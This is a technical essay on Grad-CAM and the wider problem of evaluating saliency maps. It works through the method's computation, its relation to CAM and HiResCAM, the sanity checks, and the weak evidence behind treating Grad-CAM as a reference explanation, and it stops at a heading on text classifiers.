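# Grad-CAM as a reference explanation method, and the sanity checks for saliency methods

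## Convolutional classifiers, saliency maps and reference explanations

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a method for showing which parts of an image or text raised a neural network's score for a given class. Selvaraju and colleagues introduced it in 2017 for convolutional networks, and it is still common. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of explanation methods for tissue slides, lists its advantages as needing no change to an existing network and producing heatmaps that a pathologist can inspect by eye.

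Some researchers also use Grad-CAM as the standard against which they score other explanations. One reason is that *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) reported that Grad-CAM passed two tests that some other methods failed, one with randomised weights and one with randomised training labels. Whether passing these tests justifies using Grad-CAM as a standard depends on what the tests measure and what a standard for explanations requires. Answering both questions starts with how a convolutional network computes a score.

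### From an input to a class score

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. The network receives a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, for example, as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, with 150,528 numbers in all.

The first layer is convolutional and holds a set of filters, each a small block of weights, say three pixels by three across the three colours. At every position in the photograph, the layer multiplies the 27 values under the filter by the filter's 27 weights, then sums the products and a constant, the bias. The sum is high where the patch matches the pattern in the weights, such as an edge between dark and light. The grid of sums from one filter is called a feature map, so a layer with 64 filters produces 64 feature maps.

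Two operations usually follow. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative value with zero. Pooling shrinks the maps; max pooling, for instance, keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Each later convolutional layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of maps, combining the patterns from the layer before. The maps get coarser with depth. For a photograph of this size, *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells as typical of the deep layers, against 56 by 56 in shallower ones. A single cell near the end of the network therefore corresponds to a sizeable area of the picture.

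After the last convolutional layer come one or more dense layers, in which every output is a weighted sum of all the values from the layer before. The final dense layer has one output per class. This output is the class score, also known as the logit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with a network of this kind: five convolutional layers, the first with 64 filters and the rest with 256, and then dense layers ending in 1,000 class scores. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores $S_c$ into probabilities that add up to one:

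$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Convolutional classifiers need only small changes to handle text. The network replaces each word with a vector of numbers, and a filter spans a few consecutive words (an n-gram) instead of a square of pixels, so its feature map is a row. Hu and Teng (2021) describe a common design in *An Explainable CNN Approach for Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Text*. Max pooling runs over the entire text and keeps each filter's highest value, and the dense layer weighs those values separately for each label. Each of these values can be traced to one n-gram, and *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) uses this to adapt Grad-CAM to text.

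### What the gradient of a class score measures

The gradient of a class score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly and everything else stays put. If the gradient is 2, brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. Simonyan and colleagues explain the idea through a linear approximation. Near a particular image $I_0$, the score behaves roughly like

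$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

In a linear model, the weights $w$ show how much each pixel matters. A deep network is highly nonlinear, so its $w$ is accurate only for images close to this one.

Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all these gradients in a single pass from the output back to the input. The gradient passes through a ReLU only where the value entering it was positive, and through max pooling only to the cell that held the maximum. The result therefore depends on both the network's weights and the input. Grad-CAM stops the pass partway, at the feature maps instead of the pixels, and uses the average gradient of each feature map as that map's weight.

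The calculation starts from the class score rather than the probability, which matters because the probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. If the scores are 4 for dog, 3 for cat and 1 for car, the softmax gives dog a probability of about 0.71. If the cat score then falls to 0 while the dog score stays at 4, the probability of dog rises to about 0.94, although the evidence for a dog hasn't changed. Simonyan and colleagues used class scores when they generated images to represent a class, because an increase in the probability may come entirely from lowering the scores of the other classes.

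### Saliency methods

A saliency method scores each part of an input for its importance to a model's output. The scores for one input make up a saliency map, which researchers often draw as a heatmap. Grad-CAM is one of many saliency methods.

The oldest method of this form is the plain gradient map of Simonyan and colleagues, which takes the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel and, for a colour image, keeps the largest of the three channels. High values mark the pixels where a small change would affect the score most. Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the input value, so a pixel with value zero always gets zero saliency, even if the network's output depends on it.

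Both have trouble with saturation. Imagine a score that equals the input $x$ up to 1 and stays at 1 from there on, and an input of $x = 2$. The gradient at that point is zero, and so is gradient times input, yet without the input the score would have been 0 instead of 1. Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, deals with this by starting from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image or a zero word vector, and accumulating gradients along the straight line to the actual input:

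$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t\,(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

With a baseline of zero, the saturated input receives a score of 1. In general, the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. But they depend on the choice of baseline. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that an all-zero baseline fails to highlight the body of a black object.

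SmoothGrad aims to reduce the speckle in gradient maps by averaging the maps computed for many copies of the input, each with random noise added. Guided backpropagation produces cleaner maps by altering the backward pass so that each ReLU also blocks negative gradients. The result is no longer the gradient of the class score, and Wang and colleagues note that it cannot identify parts of the input that count against the class.

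Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) redistributes the score backwards, layer by layer, according to fixed rules that differ between variants. One variant, epsilon-LRP, equals gradient times input up to a scaling factor, ignoring a term added for numerical stability.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no gradients. It hides different combinations of words or image segments, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results, giving more weight to variants close to the original input. The simple model's coefficients are the importance scores. Occlusion is a similar but cruder method that covers one patch at a time and records how far the output falls.

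In the saturation example, zero and one are correct answers to different questions. Sarpong and Commey (2026) make the general point in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every such method depends on choices about the baseline, the path or the kind of perturbation, and that asking which of two conflicting maps is correct is usually ill-posed until those choices are stated.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

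Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did to reach its output) from plausibility (how convincing the explanation is to people). Earlier evaluations often confused the two.

Wang and colleagues give an example of how a saliency map can look plausible but wrongly explain a classifier's error. The classifier labels a photograph of a husky as a wolf because of the snow in the background. Guided backpropagation may still outline the dog, since the method partly reconstructs the input image regardless of the reason for the label. The outline would also count as a hit in a localisation test, which checks whether the brightest part of the map falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the animal.

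A faithful map can also look wrong to an expert. Domeniconi and colleagues imagine a set of X-rays in which every image with a tumour happens to have a small cross at the bottom. A network trained on them will learn to detect the cross, so a map that marks the cross is faithful, but a radiologist would reject it.

For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human judgements of explanation quality to test faithfulness. They argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also rule out comparison with human-made "correct" explanations, since these encode what a model ought to use. Their worst case is a judge who consults a prediction of reoffending and a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reached its result.

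### Scoring one explanation by another

Labels show whether a classifier's answers are correct, but there are normally no labels for explanations of a trained network. The right explanation depends on what that particular network learned, including any shortcuts, and nobody knows that in advance. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem. Wang and colleagues also describe an arithmetical difficulty. A map has as many unknown scores as the input has features, but only a single prediction to determine them. If three words together produce a score of 6, their individual scores could be 1, 2 and 3, or 6, 0 and 0.

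Artificial data can provide a ground truth for saliency maps. Domeniconi and colleagues pasted six kinds of geometric shape onto busy backgrounds drawn from the same pool for every class, so that only the shape indicated the class. Their networks reached about 99% accuracy, and they then used the shape's pixels as the ground truth. This is close to the best ground truth available, but a network could still tell a triangle from a circle by one corner, and a faithful map would then mark only that corner. The test also doesn't establish how the same saliency method behaves on a network trained on X-rays.

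On real data, researchers mostly remove the parts of an image that a map marks as important and measure how far the output falls. But removal creates images unlike any in the training set, so the fall may come from the damage rather than the loss of evidence. Some versions of the test are also easy to fool. Average Drop, a popular measure, multiplies the image by the map and records the loss of confidence, so a map with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image intact and gets the best possible score. More careful variants catch such maps, but results still depend on how the test is set up. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a breast-MRI study, Grad-CAM came first on the overall deletion measure, but a rival method did better on the highest-scoring regions alone. When the researchers filled the gaps with a fixed intensity, the methods performed about as well as random masking. *Enhancing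 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which each test is a proxy with its own assumptions.

Explanations have no labels to check them against, and the available tests are contestable, so some researchers take an established method as the reference explanation and score new explanations by how closely they match it. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, call this "agreement as evaluation" and trace it to Jain and Wallace's 2019 paper, *Attention is not Explanation*. Jain and Wallace studied attention weights, which some text networks assign to each word when combining words. They treated the weights' poor correlation with gradient times input and with the effect of leaving words out as evidence against using the weights as explanations. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes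 for Predictive Tasks* (2019) repeated the comparison on medical text, on the grounds that gradient-based measures have a more straightforward interpretation. That is a reason to prefer these measures, but it does not show that they describe the model faithfully.

*Beyond Occlusion* (2025), a study of prostate-cancer classifiers, shows a problem with judging explanation methods by their agreement with a reference. It scored several methods by their agreement with occlusion maps, and also ran a removal test and a comparison with pathologists' annotations. In the removal test, all the methods from the CAM family, which includes Grad-CAM, did significantly better than occlusion itself. A CAM map may therefore have received a lower agreement score because it was more faithful than the occlusion map.

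The choice of reference matters more if established methods disagree. Neely and colleagues compared LIME, integrated gradients and three other methods on five text datasets, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. Excluding pairs of methods that work in largely the same way, the average tau was 0.43 for an older recurrent network and 0.11 for a transformer, the design behind current language models. They tested neither Grad-CAM nor a convolutional network, so these figures do not apply directly to either. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) argues that rank correlation exaggerates disagreement, because tiny differences in score can change the order, and recommends Pearson's linear correlation instead. Neely and colleagues raise a similar concern in their longer paper, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), which shows a sentence whose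 heatmaps look much alike even though their average tau is 0.01. However, they also tried Pearson's correlation and got similar results overall. They advise against evaluating explanations by agreement unless a ground-truth ranking is available.

Neely and colleagues ask what would justify treating one explanation method as the standard for others, and anyone who wants to keep a reference explanation has to answer that question. At the least, the reference method's maps should depend on what the network has learned. They should also mark the parts of the input that the score depended on, for the network and task in question, well enough that a departure from them usually signals a fault in the other explanation. Neither popularity nor plausible-looking maps can show that a method meets these requirements, and agreement with another method only raises the same question about that method. Researchers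 who use Grad-CAM as a reference cite the two sanity checks in its support. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of networks that predict how authentic people judge images to be, introduces Grad-CAM this way, noting that it passes both checks.

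## Computing Grad-CAM for an image classifier

Grad-CAM adds up the feature maps of one convolutional layer, weighting each by how strongly the class score responds to it. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it to need only one forward pass and part of a backward pass per image. The computation has six steps:

1. Run the image through the network. Keep the class score $S_c$ and the feature maps $A^1, \dots, A^K$ of the chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one, after its ReLU.
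2. Backpropagate from $S_c$ to those feature maps. This gives a gradient for every cell $(i,j)$ of every map $k$.
3. Average the gradients over the $Z$ cells of each map, to get one weight per map.
4. Multiply each map by its weight and add up the results.
5. Replace negative values with zero.
6. Enlarge the result to the size of the image by interpolation and, for display, scale it to run from 0 to 1.

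Step 3 is the formula

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

and steps 4 and 5 together are

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose the last layer has only two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. The first responds to floppy ears and the second to whiskers, and the class is "dog". The forward pass gives these maps:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&4\end{pmatrix}$$

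The backward pass gives these gradients of the dog score:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^1}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^2}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The weights are $(2+1+1+0)/4 = 1$ for ears and $(-1+0+0-1)/4 = -0.5$ for whiskers. The weighted sum and the result of the ReLU are

$$1\cdot A^1-0.5\cdot A^2=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\0&-2\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

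Dividing by the maximum gives 1 at the top left, 0.25 at the top right and 0 in the bottom row. Overlaid on the photograph, this is a bright patch in the top left corner that fades towards the right. For the class "cat", the feature maps would be the same but the gradients, and therefore the weights, would differ, so one image can yield a different map for each class.

### Where the averaging comes from

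Step 3 has its origin in an older method. In 2016 Zhou and colleagues published class activation mapping (CAM), which works only for networks with a particular ending. After the last convolutional layer, global average pooling replaces each feature map with its average, and a single dense layer turns the averages into class scores. Leaving out the bias, the score is

$$S_c=\sum_k w_k^c F^k,\qquad F^k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j A^k_{ij}$$

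where $w_k^c$ is the dense layer's weight from feature map $k$ to class $c$. CAM uses these weights directly, so its map is $\sum_k w_k^c A^k$. Changing the order of the sums shows why this makes sense:

$$S_c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is the CAM map at cell $(i,j)$. The class score is therefore the average of the map's cells, and each cell shows exactly what its position added to or subtracted from the score.

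For such a network the Grad-CAM weights follow in two lines. Raising one cell of map $k$ by a small amount raises the average $F^k$ by $1/Z$ of that amount, and the score by $w_k^c/Z$ of it. So every cell in the map has the same gradient, and averaging changes nothing:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=\frac{w_k^c}{Z}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \alpha_k^c=\frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

The factor $1/Z$ is the same for all feature maps and disappears when the result is scaled, so Grad-CAM and CAM are the same method apart from the ReLU. When Selvaraju and colleagues used both methods to draw boxes around objects on GoogLeNet, a network with this ending, the error rates were identical, at 60.09% for the top prediction and 49.34% for the top five.

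Unlike CAM, Grad-CAM doesn't require a network to have particular final layers. VGG-16, a popular network at the time, has several dense layers, so using CAM meant replacing them and retraining. The retrained network misclassified 33.40% of ImageNet images, against 30.38% for the original. Grad-CAM can also start from any differentiable output, such as a word in a caption or the answer to a question about a picture. But the derivation above doesn't apply to networks with other final layers. Their gradients can differ from cell to cell, and there is no mathematical guarantee that the average gradient is the right weight.

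### Choices in the computation

Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between spatial detail and response to whole objects. Early layers have fine grids but respond to edges and textures, while dense layers respond to whole objects but have no grid. They found that the earlier the layer, the worse its map located the object. In a 200-layer residual network, the maps stayed on the cat or the dog throughout the last group of layers but lost it in earlier groups, where the grid has a different size. They judged this by looking at examples.

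Grad-CAM maps have low resolution. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 cells, so on a photograph 224 pixels wide each cell covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels. Interpolation smooths the map but adds no detail. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM maps as a starting point for outlining objects, the results missed thin bicycles, probably because of the low resolution. *NObSP* (2026) found that Grad-CAM and three other CAM methods all scored near zero on a pixel-level measure of faithfulness. The paper attributes this to the mismatch in scale and uses a region-level measure for its main comparison. Comparisons between a Grad-CAM map and another explanation should likewise use the coarse grid, since differences between neighbouring pixels in the Grad-CAM map come from interpolation.

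**The score or the probability.** Starting from the probability instead of the class score would give a different map. With two classes, $c$ and $d$, the gradient of the probability is

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=P_c P_d\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}-\frac{\partial S_d}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

If Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the softmax probability instead of the class score in a two-class dog and cat classifier, a feature map for fur that raises both scores equally gets a weight of zero, even though the fur raised the dog score. The gradient also contains a factor that becomes tiny when the network is confident, about 0.0001 at a probability of 0.9999. Scaling the map removes this factor, but rounding errors from low-precision arithmetic may remain.

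Users sometimes want to see what distinguishes one class from another. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 papers on CAM methods, describes Finer-CAM, which explains the difference between the scores of the target class and a similar class. On photographs of bird species and car models, this located the objects better than explaining the target's score alone. The difference is therefore suited to asking why the network preferred "dog" to "cat", while the score for "dog" is suited to asking what raised that score. A reference explanation has to address the same question as the explanations it is used to evaluate.

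In the worked example, the ReLU removed the value −2 at the bottom right, where whiskers counted against "dog". Selvaraju and colleagues argue that such areas probably belong to other classes, and that a map for "dog" should show only evidence for a dog. They tested this and other choices by measuring how often the method failed to locate the object for the top prediction on ImageNet validation images.

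| Variant | Top-1 localisation error |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 59.65% |
| No ReLU on the weighted sum | 74.98% |
| Absolute values of the gradients | 58.19% |
| Largest gradient in place of the average | 59.96% |
| Backward pass as in guided backpropagation | 59.14% |
| Backward pass as in deconvolution | 83.95% |

(Deconvolution is an older relative of guided backpropagation. At each ReLU it passes back every positive gradient, even where the forward value was negative.)

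The ReLU clearly helps to locate objects. The test is less informative about the other rows because most ImageNet images contain only one of the classes, so it rarely penalizes a method for mixing up classes within an image. Absolute gradients did slightly better than standard Grad-CAM, but they treat evidence against a class as evidence for it, and Selvaraju and colleagues thought the maps looked worse.

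The ReLU discards information. To recover it, Selvaraju and colleagues flip the sign of the gradients and run the same steps, which gives a map of the regions whose removal should make the network more confident in the class. In the example, the weights become −1 and 0.5, and the only positive cell is the bottom right, with a value of 2. Checking whether another explanation correctly identifies evidence against a class requires this second map or the version without the ReLU.

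Normalising a Grad-CAM map by dividing it by its maximum makes it easier to view but hides how large the values were. A faint map for a class that isn't in the image then looks as bright as a strong map for one that is. Selvaraju and colleagues used the raw values in one test, where they treated a low maximum as a sign that the class was absent. In another example, they imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat until VGG-16 assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to "airliner". The map for the dog's class, "boxer", still marked the dog, although the network gave that class a probability of about $10^{-20}$. They reasonably present this as robustness to manipulation, but it also means that a clear map is no evidence that the network gave the class a high probability.

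Scaling matters more without the ReLU. The values in the example run from −2 to 4, and stretching them onto the range 0 to 1 moves the empty cell from 0 to 0.33, so it appears at a third of full brightness. Dividing by the largest absolute value instead keeps the empty cell at 0.

After the ReLU, many cells in a map may be exactly zero, and their ranking then depends on how the software breaks ties. In *endoExplain*, a study of colonoscopy images, Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco (2026) selected the top 20% of pixels in 6,000 maps from five CAM methods and a random baseline. In 1,233 of these maps, the cut-off fell within a group of tied pixels. They fixed a rule for such cases and reported it.

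### Guided Grad-CAM

A Grad-CAM map can show that the network's evidence for "tiger cat" lay on the cat, but it's too coarse to show whether the stripes mattered. Guided backpropagation produces fine detail, but its maps for "cat" and "dog" look almost the same. Selvaraju and colleagues combined the two. They enlarge the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiply it, pixel by pixel, with the guided backpropagation map:

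$$\text{Guided Grad-CAM} = \text{upsampled } L^c \times \text{guided backpropagation map}$$

In the result, the stripes and pointed ears of the cat stand out and the dog is dark.

Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM come from the same paper, but evidence for one does not carry over to the other. In Guided Grad-CAM, the Grad-CAM heatmap determines which regions stay visible, and guided backpropagation supplies the detail inside them. Guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image whatever the network has learned, so the sharp stripes may come from the photograph rather than from the network's decision. The distinction matters because Adebayo and colleagues reported that Guided Grad-CAM failed the sanity checks, and because the two main studies with human participants in the original paper used Guided Grad-CAM.

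### What averaging can do wrong

Suppose a single feature map has four cells with gradients 4, −2, 0 and 0. Only the second cell is active, with a value of 1.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Activation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradient is $(4-2+0+0)/4 = 0.5$, so Grad-CAM gives the second cell a value of 0.5, and after scaling this cell is the brightest spot on the map. But its gradient is −2, so more activation there would lower the score. If a single dense layer follows the feature map, the cell lowered the score by exactly 2 points. The average is positive only because of the first cell's gradient of 4, even though the activation in that cell is zero.

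Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this error and proposed leaving out the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies gradient and activation cell by cell and only then adds up the feature maps:

$$L^c_{\text{HiRes}}=\sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for multiplication cell by cell. In the example the second cell gets −2, and the ReLU removes it.

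For networks in which one dense layer follows the last convolutional layer, Draelos and Carin prove that the HiResCAM map is correct. The score is then a weighted sum of all the cells plus a bias:

$$S_c=\sum_k\sum_i\sum_j w^{c,k}_{ij}A^k_{ij}+b_c$$

The gradient at each cell is its weight $w^{c,k}_{ij}$, so gradient times activation is exactly what that cell contributes to the score. Before the ReLU, the cells of the HiResCAM map therefore sum to the score minus the bias. Grad-CAM replaces the separate weights within a feature map with their average, which breaks this equality.

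Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree whenever the gradient is constant within each feature map. This is always true at the last convolutional layer of a network that ends in global average pooling and one dense layer. Draelos and Carin include residual networks (ResNets), GoogLeNet and DenseNets in this group. At that layer, CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map after scaling. In the worked example with ears and whiskers, the gradients vary, but HiResCAM's values of 8, 2, 0 and −4 happen to give the same map as Grad-CAM's after the ReLU and scaling.

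Neither method has a guarantee for networks with several dense layers, such as VGG-16. The proof covers only which cells of the last convolutional layer's grid the network used, and each cell depends on a large area of the photograph.

Draelos and Carin measured Grad-CAM's error on a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121, which they modified to end in one dense layer without global average pooling. On the PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, the average distance between the Grad-CAM map and the locations that the network used ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. The proof justified using HiResCAM's map as the ground truth, so HiResCAM's own distance was necessarily zero.

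Draelos and Carin showed 42 online workers 250 pairs of maps, each with one map from Grad-CAM and one from HiResCAM, and collected 3,750 answers. For most classes, the workers found the Grad-CAM map bigger, smoother and more focused on the object. For dogs, Grad-CAM's highlight was the bigger one in 71% of answers and HiResCAM's in 14%. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with the true outlines of objects, with an average overlap of 31.8% against 29.1% on the ResNet. Draelos and Carin explain that averaging spreads the highlight beyond the cells that the network used, and the extra area often happens to lie on the object. An error in the method can therefore make its maps more plausible and raise their scores on tests that measure overlap with objects.

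### The founding paper's evidence

Selvaraju and colleagues supported Grad-CAM with localisation tests, studies with human participants and a comparison with occlusion maps. Only the comparison with occlusion maps was meant to measure faithfulness, and all three predate the sanity checks.

**Localisation.** The ImageNet localisation challenge requires a class and a box around the object. For each predicted class, Selvaraju and colleagues computed the Grad-CAM map, kept the cells above 15% of the maximum, and drew a box around the largest connected area. The network was trained without boxes. The table lists the errors on VGG-16. The CAM row is for the retrained version of VGG-16, and c-MWP is a rival method that passes probabilities backwards through the network.

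| Method | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Top-1 classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |
| CAM | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |
| Backpropagation (plain gradients) | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |
| c-MWP | 70.92% | 63.04% | 30.38% |

(The test of variants above cropped the images differently, so its figure for standard Grad-CAM is higher.)

Grad-CAM localizes objects considerably better than plain gradients, but its lead over CAM is doubtful. A box counts as correct only if the predicted class is also correct, and the CAM network classified fewer images correctly. Among correctly classified images, Grad-CAM located the object in about 62% ($43.49/69.62$) and CAM in about 64% ($42.80/66.60$). Grad-CAM's advantage is that it roughly matches CAM without retraining the network.

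Grad-CAM also did better in two further tests. In a version of the "pointing game", which checks whether the brightest point of the map falls on the object, Grad-CAM was right 70.58% of the time and c-MWP 60.30%. When used as a starting point for training a network to outline objects, Grad-CAM maps led to an overlap score of 49.6, compared with 44.6 for CAM maps. All these tests assume that the network recognises an object from the part of the image that shows it.

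**Human studies.** Selvaraju and colleagues first tested whether people could tell which class a map was about. They took photographs with exactly two kinds of object, made maps for one of them, and asked 43 online workers to name it. They used 90 image-class pairs and four methods, and collected nine ratings for each map. Workers chose correctly in 61.23% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. Multiplying deconvolution maps by Grad-CAM raised accuracy from 53.33% to 60.37%. Guessing between two options would give about 50%, so even the best method was only about 11 percentage points better than chance.

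In the second study, on trust, 54 workers saw maps from VGG-16 and from AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, for images that both had classified correctly. They rated which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 (AlexNet clearly better) to +2 (VGG-16 clearly better). The average was +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and +1.00 with guided backpropagation. Workers could thus pick out the better network from its maps, but they did nearly as well with guided backpropagation. Neither study tested Grad-CAM maps on their own or showed that the maps were faithful to the networks.

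**A biased classifier.** Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. The network did well on similar images but reached only 82% accuracy on a test set balanced by gender. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and in the training images 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Selvaraju and colleagues then added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images the same, and accuracy rose to 90%. The maps led them to a real fault, but balancing the data would probably have helped whatever the maps had shown, so the improvement is only weak support for the maps' accuracy.

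**Correlation with occlusion maps.** The claim that Grad-CAM is faithful rests on a single comparison. Selvaraju and colleagues wrote that they needed a "reference explanation", and chose occlusion as the obvious candidate. They then computed the rank correlation between the occlusion map and each method's map. These are the averages over 2,510 images from PASCAL VOC 2007:

| Method | Rank correlation with occlusion |
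|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.254 |
| c-MWP | 0.220 |
| CAM | 0.208 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.168 |

Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than earlier methods, but the evidence is weak. The correlation of 0.254 between the Grad-CAM and occlusion maps is low, so the patches mostly rank differently in the two maps, and the gap to the next method is small. The occlusion map also depends on the patch size. They tried six sizes from 10 to 90 pixels and preferred 35 because the maps looked sharp but smooth. Guided Grad-CAM scored higher than Grad-CAM, yet it later failed the sanity checks. The main problem is that the claim of faithfulness rests on agreement with occlusion, which nobody had shown to be a suitable reference. Neely and colleagues criticise this practice as "agreement as evaluation".

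### Grad-CAM among its variants

Dozens of variants have appeared since, and most change only how the feature maps are weighted. *Explainable Face Presentation Attack Detection via Ensemble-CAM* (2025) gives the formulas of the best-known ones. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients, which helps when an image contains several objects of the same class. It doesn't fix the averaging error, because in the example with gradients 4, −2, 0 and 0 it ignores the −2, so the feature map again gets a positive weight and the second cell lights up. Score-CAM uses no gradients. It masks the image with each feature map and uses the network's score for the masked image as that map's weight.

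Eshghi and colleagues call gradient-based methods the reference point for most CAM research. They describe Grad-CAM as simple, fast and class-specific, but say that its maps are coarse and its gradients fade when the network is saturated. They conclude that no weighting rule yet produces faithful, high-resolution maps with little computation and also works with all network architectures. They also warn that papers measure success so differently that their results often can't be compared.

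Grad-CAM is appealing partly because it is fast. In *Fusion-CAM*, Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026) timed it at 0.028 seconds per ImageNet image, against about 4 seconds for Score-CAM. In their tests on a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the worst Average Drop of seven methods on ImageNet, at 26.32%, compared with 20.13% for Score-CAM and 13.25% for their own combination of the two. But Average Drop favours maps that cover a lot of the image. When they instead removed and restored pixels in order of importance, Grad-CAM scored 42.96, close to Score-CAM's 43.77 and ahead of Grad-CAM++ at 39.14. Grad-CAM may compare less well with methods outside the CAM family. *CAMBench-QR* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which methods that propagate back to the pixels were often more faithful than CAM variants, though noisier.

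Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco found the largest differences. They trained networks to recognise polyps (growths in the bowel) and checked whether the brightest point of each map fell on the polyp. On 172 images to which their main network gave a score of at least 0.9, Grad-CAM's brightest point missed the polyp in 50.6% of cases and HiResCAM's in 5.8%. Choosing the centre of every image would have missed it in 47.1%.

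These figures are hard to interpret. The main network was an EfficientNet-B0, which normally ends in global average pooling, so the two methods should give identical maps at the last layer. Alcaraz Machado and Rodríguez Blanco do not explain why the results differ. The cause could be the exact layer the software used or another implementation detail. A map that misses the polyp may also still be faithful, because the network may well have learned to look for something else. Of the 721 polyp images used for training, 702 showed polyps that doctors had lifted and dyed, and only 19 showed ordinary ones like those in the test. Their deletion test could not settle whether the maps were faithful, because blanking out random pixels lowered the score more than blanking out the pixels that any of the maps had marked.

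They then repeated the comparison on the same 172 images with nine trained networks, three of each of three types. Grad-CAM's miss rate ranged from 10.5% to 93.0% and HiResCAM's from 2.3% to 65.7%. The ranking of the methods also changed between networks, so a ranking of CAM methods from one network is a poor guide to which method to trust on another.

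## Computing Grad-CAM for a convolutional text classifier

Grad-CAM can be applied to text because each value in a feature map comes from a known span of words. But its gradient averaging does not account for max pooling, so a text version has to treat the pooled values differently.

### The standard text network

Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, described the design that later studies treat as standard. Each word becomes a vector of 300 numbers, learned beforehand from 100 billion words of news text. For a filter that spans $h$ words, the value at position $i$ of the feature map is

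$$A^k_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{w}_k\cdot \mathbf{x}_{i:i+h-1} + b_k\big)$$

A sentence of $n$ words has $n-h+1$ such positions, so a three-word filter produces a feature map of 18 values for a 20-word sentence. Max pooling then keeps one value per filter:

$$v_k = \max_i A^k_i$$

Kim used filters of three, four and five words, 100 of each, so a sentence of any length becomes 300 numbers. One dense layer turns these into class scores. With little tuning, the network correctly classified 81.5% of sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

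The seventh cell in a three-word filter's feature map depends only on words seven, eight and nine, so it is far easier to trace to its input than a deep cell in an image network. But Grad-CAM adds feature maps cell by cell, which it can't do directly when filters of different widths produce maps of different lengths.

### From filters to words to n-grams

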